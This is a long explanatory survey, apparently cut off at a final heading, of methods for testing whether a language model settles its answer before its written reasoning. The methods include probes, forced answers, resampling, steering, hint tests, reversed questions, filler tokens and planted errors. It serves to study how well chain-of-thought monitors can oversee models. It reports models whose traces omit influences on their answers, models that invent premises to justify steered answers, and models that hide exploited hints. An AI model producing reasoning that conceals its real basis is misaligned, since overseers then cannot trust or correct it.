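# Testing whether a language model's answer is fixed before its written reasoning

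## What it means for an answer to be fixed before the reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. It may run from a few sentences to many pages, as the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a figure, and sometimes changes course. The model may have had its answer before it wrote the first word of the trace, even though readers naturally assume that the trace led to the answer because the answer comes last. In that case, the trace is a justification, accurate or not, of an answer the model already had.

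A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The prompt goes through the same layers, so the model has processed the whole question before it writes the first token of its trace. That processing could already produce something that amounts to an answer. Every sentence in the trace also becomes input to whatever the model writes afterwards.

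All these calculations use the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and record or alter its activations. Users of a closed model can only send and receive text.

### Why overseers care

Developers read traces to catch misbehaviour, usually with a chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that reads the trace and reports what it reveals. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect the activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine tool use and whatever reasoning is available. The system adds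 roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitors. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

Monitoring a model's reasoning trace depends on the trace having something to do with the decision. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, grants that monitoring would fail if a system's written thoughts diverged from its actions. Suppose an agent writes that it has checked a command and found it harmless, and then runs the command. The monitor has read the reason for the decision only if the check produced it. If the agent had already decided, the text is a justification, and the agent might have written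 something quite different before running the same command. This worry has some basis, since Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning.

The question is also becoming more pressing. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it out, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. A model that can do more reasoning before it writes anything can presumably settle more questions by then too, though none of these sources measures that directly.

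### Four claims

People who say that an answer "was already fixed" may mean any of four things:

1. An observer can decode the answer from the model's activations.
2. The model can state the answer if someone stops the reasoning.
3. The distribution of final answers hardly changes, whatever the model writes next.
4. An early internal state causes the final answer.

Each has its own check, and the checks need different kinds of access.

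Decoding uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the model's final answer from its activations. The experimenter runs the model on several hundred questions, records the activations at a chosen token, labels each record with the model's final answer, and trains the classifier on these records. The experimenter then tests the probe on questions left out of training. A pre-trace probe uses activations from the last token before the reasoning begins. This method requires access to the model's weights, or activations supplied by someone who has that access.

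Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC). For a task with yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model went on to answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen question that it went on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC describes a ranking across many questions, so no single answer has one. It also needs a baseline, because the wording of a question often hints at the answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, only slightly above the 0.631 scored by a classifier that had only the text. At the end of the trace, the probes scored 0.976.

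A probe's high score does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a probe may succeed by using information recoverable from the prompt, whether or not that information affects the model's choice. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only the limits of one probe on one set of questions.

To test whether the model can state its answer partway through the trace, the experimenter cuts the trace off, adds a phrase such as "the final answer is", and records the model's output, called the forced answer. This requires control over the text of the trace but no access to the weights. Telling the model to answer without any reasoning similarly tests whether it can state an answer at the very start, and requires only prompts and outputs. Forced answers and probes can disagree. *How Post-Training Influences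 Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that an answer readable early in the activations may not be the one the model would give at that point, or one that would survive the remaining computation. On its algorithmic tasks, the forced answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

Resampling tests the claim about distributions. A model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different traces and answers. The experimenter keeps the trace up to some sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts the answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran 100 continuations from each sentence and treated the model as having converged once more than 98% of them agreed. "Whatever the model writes next" therefore means whatever it would plausibly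 write. An experimenter could still change the answer by inserting text the model would not have produced.

Resampling is a purely behavioural test, like the forced answer, and does not read a model's activations. It is usually classed as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Bogdan and colleagues present it alongside two techniques that do examine internal attention patterns. Resampling requires the same access as the forced answer. Runs from the start require only prompts and outputs, but runs from the middle require control over the trace, which many closed services do not allow.

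Causation is the most demanding to test, because the experimenter must change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes. The usual method is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. This requires access to the weights and a way to edit the activations mid-run. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered with the direction their pre-trace probe had found. Because any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a model, they compared the result with an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and the probe's direction flipped more answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tool use and flipped between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

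Even this evidence doesn't fully support the claim as worded. Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its trace and final answer, so part of the effect may have come from directly changing the choice of answer token. They acknowledge this and conclude only that the direction affects the answer and is available early. Showing that the early state caused the effect would require changing only that state.

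Each of the four claims also needs to specify when the answer settles, which may be before the trace, halfway through it or in its last line. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the model's guesses change up to a certain step in the trace, after which further steps seem to have no causal influence on the answer. "Fixed before the reasoning" is the extreme case, in which that step comes at the beginning.

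### Predictable is not the same as computed

The example below, whose counts are all invented, shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose someone asks a model for 347 × 286 and lets it reason, and it gives the correct answer, 99,242, in 98 of 100 runs. The experimenter then takes one typical trace and stops it after each line. At every stop, the experimenter makes the model answer immediately 100 times and, separately, lets it finish in its own way 100 times.

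| Last line written | Correct when forced to answer | Correct when left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 1 | 98 |
| 347 × 200 = 69,400 | 1 | 98 |
| 347 × 80 = 27,760 | 4 | 99 |
| 347 × 6 = 2,082 | 71 | 99 |
| The sum is 99,242 | 100 | 100 |

The outcome was almost certain before the model wrote anything (right-hand column), even though the model could not produce the answer until most of the work was on the page (middle column). The outcome is predictable because the model has a reliable procedure and will almost surely carry it out, much as one can predict that a competent clerk with pencil and paper will get a sum right. Nothing here suggests that 99,242 existed anywhere in the model at the start. An experimenter who had only the right-hand column, and who mistook a stable distribution for an early decision, would wrongly conclude that the trace played no part in producing the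 answer, when the model did all the arithmetic there.

The same column can mislead about individual sentences. If the model had started with 350 × 286 = 100,100 and then subtracted 3 × 286 = 858, it would have reached the same product. Replacing the first line therefore doesn't change the distribution, which makes the line look unimportant even though the model needs some line like it. Bogdan and colleagues describe the opposite problem with forced answers. When a necessary step reliably comes late, the forced answers before it are all poor, so they don't show that earlier sentences had already made the step inevitable.

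Now suppose a model is asked for the chemical symbol for gold. It answers "Au" in 100 of 100 answers forced before any reasoning, and in 100 of 100 finished runs. The answer is available at the start, and the trace adds nothing to the model's ability to give it. But these counts don't show where the final "Au" comes from when the model does write a trace. It might come from the same early recall, or the model might copy it from an earlier line of the trace. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention on the text or the activations.

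Real tasks fall between the two. Cox and colleagues tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Probes applied before the trace predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most of them. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the models also gained most from writing a trace, as one would expect if the models worked out the deductions as they wrote.

### Post-hoc, unfaithful and harmful

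Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes when its answer is already determined. Lanham, Chen and colleagues noted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. If the model recalls the symbol for gold and its trace reads "I remember that gold is Au", the trace is both post-hoc and faithful. If the trace instead derives the symbol from the Latin *aurum*, every statement in it is true, but the trace may be unfaithful because the model may never have performed that derivation.

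Post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily a fault. Cox and colleagues argue that it makes sense for a model with limited computing time, because when an early answer is very likely right, deriving it again is wasteful, and returning to it is better than following a mistake in the written reasoning. It becomes a problem when the early answer is wrong. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards false answers, the models sometimes invented a premise to fit, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Because the steering forced these errors, the experiment shows that models can reason this way but not how often they do so without steering.

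The second kind is easier for a monitor to catch than the first, because the gap between premises and conclusion is visible in the text. A trace with sound reasoning may be the hardest to catch, because checking it line by line would reveal no errors. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which offers preliminary evidence from one open-weight model, describes reasoning that was often sound at each step even though the model had committed to its answer earlier.

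If editing a trace changes the answer, the trace influences the answer but doesn't necessarily explain it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models given a finished chain of reasoning tended to copy the answer stated in the text without retracing the steps. Changing that stated answer would change the output, even though the steps before it would not explain the output. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the right answer was available early in fewer than 5% of trials and built up gradually as the reasoning went on. Tests that used only finished chains would miss this gradual calculation.

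## Behavioural tests: hints, deleted reasoning and planted errors

People without access to a model's activations can still change its input and compare its outputs. Adding hints or reversing questions changes only the prompt, so these tests work on any service that shows the reasoning trace. Deleting, corrupting or rewording the reasoning also requires control over the trace. Researchers designed most of these tests to measure faithfulness, and the results are weaker evidence of when an answer was fixed than readers tend to assume.

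### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue. The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

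Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted biasing features in prompts, for example by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but the reason never appeared in the traces. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their traces included an acknowledgement of this in under 2% of cases.

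Young then tested the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. They acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim about their own earlier answer.

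These figures depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 69.7% of the switched answers, while a set of keyword rules backed by three other models found it in 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%, presumably because the rules accepted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on him. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

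An answer can also switch by chance. To limit this, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, and makes them open-ended so that a random guess seldom matches the hint. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, sample a thousand or more traces with the cue and as many without it. In an invented example, a model gives the target answer in 60% of runs with the cue and 45% without. At least 15 of every 60 target answers given with the cue, or a quarter, then needed it. If far fewer than a quarter of the traces behind those answers mention the cue, some omit a real influence, although the experimenter can't tell which ones.

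A trace that leaves out the hint's influence does not show that the model chose the hinted answer at once and wrote the trace to fit. This could well happen on ordinary hinted questions, since Bürger and colleagues found that their models did not need a trace to choose the hinted option, although the Qwen models chose it much less often when they reasoned. The same team also has the best evidence for distinguishing an omitted cause from an early decision.

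They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid patients from 22 attributes, choosing among ten conditions. They kept only the cases in which the model, when made to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either as a reason. These omissions cannot come from an answer the model was ready to give at the start, because it could not have stated the diagnosis before it reasoned. A probe might still find a sign of the diagnosis before the reasoning, since the 1% threshold concerns only what the model could state.

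Bürger and colleagues also tested when the attributes had their effect. They took traces written without the attribute, found the point where the model's forced answer stopped changing, and inserted the attribute there without changing the earlier reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

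### Reversing the question

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by asking each question in two forms, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". A model that answers "yes" to both or "no" to both has contradicted itself.

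Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. One of those traces included the claim that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the answers to both questions are compared.

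The full test used 4,834 pairs and ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and it did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Sonnet did slightly worse with a larger budget because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't show how current models would perform. The team also estimates that roughly 2% of pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the lowest rates, and an ambiguous pair can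 make a consistent model look contradictory.

The lean towards "yes" or "no" depends on the wording of the question, so whatever produces it is present before the trace begins. It is less clear how the lean leads to the answer. The model might settle on "no" and then find reasons, or the wording might lead it to recall different facts, which then lead it to "no". Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation but concede that they have not established it. Their best support comes from pairs in which the model cites the same facts both times but changes the argument, which make up a median of 18% of flagged pairs across models. In a median of 52%, the facts change but the style of argument does not, and for those pairs I think faulty recall is still a serious alternative explanation. Using probes, they also found some evidence that the model's activations partly encode the lean before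 the reasoning starts, which the contradictory answers alone could not have shown.

A model that passes the test may still have fixed its answers before writing its reasoning. If it has learned enough about both places, it can produce correct and consistent answers immediately, then write reasoning that has no effect on them.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single case, found that it failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out the rest. Its written argument did not establish the answer. The model may have recalled the answer, guessed it or worked it out without writing the steps down, and the gap in the argument does not show when it did so.

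### Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler

If the trace produced the answer, removing the trace should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 traces for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked for the answer each time. They plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the full trace, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the cut never changed the answer, and a higher score means the answer depended on more of the text.

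| Task | Score | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (civil-service logic questions) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks. LogiQA is unusual because the reasoning changed many answers but barely affected accuracy. An experimenter who compared only accuracy with and without the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

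The same paper is the source of the often-repeated claim that larger models reason less faithfully. Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On sums, the two answers matched more often as the models grew and as the sums got easier. A simpler reading is that the larger model needed the trace less. The smallest models also break the trend, apparently because they could not use a trace at all. The traces in the main experiment averaged only four sentences, so these results may not apply to a model that writes for pages.

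If a model gives the same answer after its trace is deleted, it didn't need the trace to reach that answer. It may still have used the trace when it had one, and the trace may still have been faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a trace mostly where the model's initial belief was strong, whereas unfaithful traces were more likely where it was weak. If that holds generally, the questions where deletion changes the answer least aren't the ones where traces are most often unfaithful.

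Deleting the reasoning also reduces the computation a model does before answering, since it does a little more for every token it processes. To control for this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, which kept the extra tokens. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and they concluded that the model was not using the extra tokens for unwritten reasoning.

That result does not hold for all newer models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on synthetic reasoning tasks and found that meaningless filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though not in every model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites work by Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. A model that gives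 its usual answer after a page of dots may therefore have worked it out while processing the dots, so the answer may not have been fixed at the start. To test timing, an experimenter should also collect an answer with no filler and compare the two.

### Planting errors and rewording

The experimenter can also corrupt the reasoning instead of removing it. Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, let the original model continue from there, and asked for the answer. In one algebra problem, 24% of the households with a television had at least four, and the planted sentence changed this to 20%. The model used the wrong figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. On the same kind of scale as before, the scores ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy, and the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

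A changed answer shows that the model uses its trace. It doesn't show that the original answer was still undecided at that point, because a false statement can change an answer the model had already reached.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake without comment. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) notes that models can recover from earlier errors in their reasoning, but not always, and that recovery depends on the type of error and the task. Some planted errors also give the model no reason to change its answer. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of theirs to be plausible mistakes, so up to a fifth may have been of this kind. The experimenter has to read what the model wrote after the error. If the correct figure reappears there, the model has repaired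 the mistake, and the unchanged answer is not evidence that it had stopped using the trace.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a large version of this test on medical questions. They shortened reasoning traces, deleted steps, swapped decisive words and paraphrased, and accuracy usually did not change. The models also did no better with reasoning than without it. The title states a strong conclusion, but as Xu and colleagues recognise, the models still had the intact question and could have solved it again.

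They also edited the question. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across their models, 72.9% of such edits to clinically meaningful details changed neither the trace nor the answer. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The unchanged trace is more revealing, because it addresses the original question instead of the edited one. But a model that misread the question and reached its answer by reasoning from that misreading would produce the same text as a model that had already settled on the drug.

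Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of a trace carries information a human reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues used a model that had not seen the question to reword the opening sentences of each trace, then had the original model continue from the reworded version. They left the ending unchanged because it nearly always states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the original wording probably held no hidden information that helped the model. The result is almost no help in determining when the answer was fixed, because the answer should stay the same after rewording whether it was fixed beforehand or depends on what the sentences mean.

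### Failing one test and passing another

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging a whole trace by the hint test. Any explanation in words has to compress a calculation spread across many layers, and it can leave out one cause while reporting other steps accurately. They call this incompleteness, and they tested the idea by running other tests on traces that had failed the hint test.

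In three small open-weight models, at least 80% of switches to the hinted answer came with a reasoning trace that did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each of these traces with a single "..." and left the hint in the prompt. In many settings the model then no longer gave the hinted answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. In two larger models the figure reached 72%. I find this their most useful result on timing, because it is hard to maintain that the hinted answer was fixed before the reasoning in cases where removing the reasoning changed the answer.

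Another test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step and checks whether its immediate answer changes. This alters the weights, so the test is not purely behavioural. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the eligible traces contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. But a trace is eligible only if the model gives the same answer with and without it, so a trace can pass the test and still be post-hoc.

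Zaman and Srivastava next sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached about 90% with batches of 16. They take the increase with batch size as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. I'm not convinced, since the chance rises with batch size whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentioned it at random in 5% of its traces, 56% of batches of 16 would contain at least one mention. They point out that the curves stayed nearly flat for other hints in the small models, but a mention rate close to zero would also produce nearly flat curves.

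Their last test separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter pairs the hinted question with the trace the model wrote before it saw the hint, and records how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. For the indirect effect, the original question is paired with the trace written under the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every task, even though these traces never mentioned the hint. When a metadata tag gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

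The judge that decided which traces mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava disclose this, and they report that the filler and unlearning results held when they kept only traces containing none of the hint's words. The indirect effect also has a weakness as evidence about timing. A trace written under the hint will often end by stating the hinted answer, and a model given that trace may copy it, as the small Qwen models did with finished chains. The trace would then carry the hint's influence even if the model had chosen its answer before it started writing. To rule out copying, an experimenter would have to remove every statement of the answer from the trace before transplanting it.

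## Stopping the reasoning early and asking for an answer

Deleting a whole trace shows whether the model's answer depends on it, but not when the model reaches that answer. To find out when, an experimenter can stop the reasoning after each sentence and force an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did with short traces. Researchers have since done the same with reasoning models, whose traces can be thousands of tokens long, and most find that the forced answer stops changing well before the reasoning ends. It is much less clear that the model has made its decision by then.

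### Building an answer trajectory

The experimenter first lets the model finish its reasoning and saves the trace. A script then cuts the trace after each sentence and builds one input per cut. Each input contains the question, the trace up to the cut, the marker that closes the reasoning, and an answer prefix, which is the start of a reply that lacks only the answer. The model completes the reply, and the experimenter records the answer, its probability, or both. One more input, with no reasoning, provides a baseline, so a trace of n sentences needs n + 1 forced answers.

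The prefix matters because some models keep reasoning after being told to stop. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had no prefix, and when its reasoning ended very early, it continued reasoning in the answer section. Such a reply doesn't show what the model could have answered at the cut. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fit the prefix to the task. For multiple-choice questions, they supply a fixed-format reply that stops just before the answer letter, then record the most probable letter.

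A model can also fail to give a usable answer when its reasoning is cut short. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests how models interpret the words "some" and "or", and 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning traces for "some" gave an invalid answer at one or more cuts. Results that exclude those traces describe only the remaining ones.

The sequence of forced answers is the answer trajectory, and its last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ. A model often switches to another answer for a sentence or two and then returns. Datta and colleagues remove these brief switches with a rule they call hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared at k consecutive cuts. The rule uses only the current and earlier answers, so an experimenter could apply it while the model is still writing.

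Here is an invented trajectory for a multiple-choice question with a trace of eight sentences.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

The raw trajectory switches three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. Hold-for-2 doesn't count the single B, so only the switch to D remains. The rule registers this switch at the sixth sentence, one step after the first D, because it requires two Ds in a row.

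Smoothing can also place the last switch much earlier. If the model had switched to B at the seventh sentence and back to D at the eighth, the last switch in the raw answers would be at the end of the trace. After smoothing, it would still be at the sixth sentence.

### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change. These averages match their smoothed trajectories, while the same calculation on the raw trajectories gives roughly 37% and 550 tokens. The averages also combine four tasks on which the model behaved very differently.

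| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Never switched, raw (%) | Never switched, smoothed (%) | Raw switches per trace | Tokens after last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 98.8 | 0.21 | 856 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.0 | 3.59 | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 63.0 | 0.85 | 107 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 23.5 | 7.15 | 1,193 |

The model almost never reconsidered its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on more than three-quarters of the maths problems, so the overall result depends on the mix of tasks. The result for tools matters most to anyone monitoring agents, and it fits the finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues that activations can predict a tool call before any reasoning. It may partly reflect easy questions, since a model should pick a tool at once when the request plainly calls for it.

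A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning without knowing the correct one. Datta and colleagues also ran tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where accuracy was 5.2%. The smoothed answer never switched in 48.9% of traces. Even if those included every correct answer, more than 40% of all traces kept the same wrong answer from start to finish.

The token counts seem to leave out traces that never switched. For tool choice, the text after the last switch makes up only 57% of the reasoning, and that share would have to be much higher if the 98.8% of traces without a switch were counted in full. The figure of 856 tokens would then be based on about a dozen traces out of 1,000, yet it appears to have the same weight in the headline average as the other three figures.

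The maths row may also understate how often answers changed. Datta and colleagues chose problems whose correct answer is a single token and recorded only the most probable next token at each cut, but a wrong answer along the way could be longer. In an example from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Qwen3-14B begins 49, 420 and 406 with the same token, so this kind of recording could miss a change from 42 to 4.

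Few maths answers are fixed at the start, but many settle early. In *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B worked through 500 competition-style problems from MATH-500. In 88% of traces, the forced answer became correct early and stayed correct at every later cut. The median point at which it settled in those traces was 21% of the way through.

### The commitment boundary

A forced answer can stay the same while its probability rises sharply, so in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues track the model's confidence. They define step confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any first token of an answer when its reasoning is cut off after a given sentence. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in step confidence. If confidence were 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95 after each of four sentences, the boundary would be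 the third sentence, with a rise of 0.62.

They also sort the cuts into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the full trace. If the model's confidence is below the threshold, it has no guess. Above the threshold, it has either a mid-guess, which differs from its eventual answer, or a final guess, which matches that answer.

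Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate science questions. Confidence usually rose abruptly. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The point at which confidence rose depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. In every trace they evaluated, confidence then stayed above the halfway threshold until the end.

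A reader would struggle to find the boundary in the text, because sentences that open with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, found a similar gap by searching traces from Qwen3.5-9B and a model trained from it for explicit statements of the answer. The forced answer had usually settled long before the end of the trace, but only 30–61% of traces, depending on the model and the problems, stated the answer before the end with no contrary statement afterward.

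*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* defines step confidence in two ways. Its appendix defines it as the probability of the first token of the *final* answer. When a model is confident of a guess it later drops, its step confidence is high under the main definition but low under the appendix's. The largest rise under the main definition could therefore mark commitment to an answer the model later abandoned. Under the appendix's definition, confident guesses partway through the reasoning would hardly ever appear, although Scalena and colleagues report many. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose between the two definitions.

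#### Which traces the average covers

Scalena and colleagues wanted to study reasoning that improves the answer, so they dropped every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning. The filter suits their purpose, but it means their average position can't be used to measure how often answers are fixed at the start. Suppose the model has the right answer from the beginning in 60 of 100 traces, and in the other 40 the boundary falls halfway through on average. The average position is 50% after the filter, but 20% if the 60 early answers are counted as zero.

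They also dropped traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This must have removed most traces that end in a wrong answer, including the kind that was so common on Humanity's Last Exam. The reported positions therefore describe successful reasoning, while the excluded traces are a greater concern for monitoring.

#### Corrupting the numbers on each side

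Scalena and colleagues tested whether text after the boundary matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They chose a random share of the numbers, raised or lowered each by up to 5, and forced an answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary.

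| Share of numbers altered | Answers preserved, corrupted before the boundary (%) | Answers preserved, corrupted after the boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The gap is large, but the design favours a large gap. A model given the corrupted prefix has no clean copy of the working, while one given the full trace still has all the correct working up to the boundary. That working is enough to produce the answer, since the uncorrupted prefix did so in every trace kept for the test. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions and alter the same number of figures on each side of the boundary.

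Copying may widen the gap further. Models tend to follow answer text in the trace, as the small Qwen models did in *The Last Word Often Wins*. If the sentence at the boundary states the answer, changing one digit there could therefore change the output without affecting any reasoning.

The second row also counts against the claim that later steps have no causal influence. Altering half the late numbers changed 28% of the answers, so that text still affected some of them. Scalena and colleagues themselves caution against treating the later text as useless. They suggest it might adjust the model's internal confidence or help with later turns of a conversation, and a forced answer would not measure either effect.

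#### Finding the boundary while the model writes

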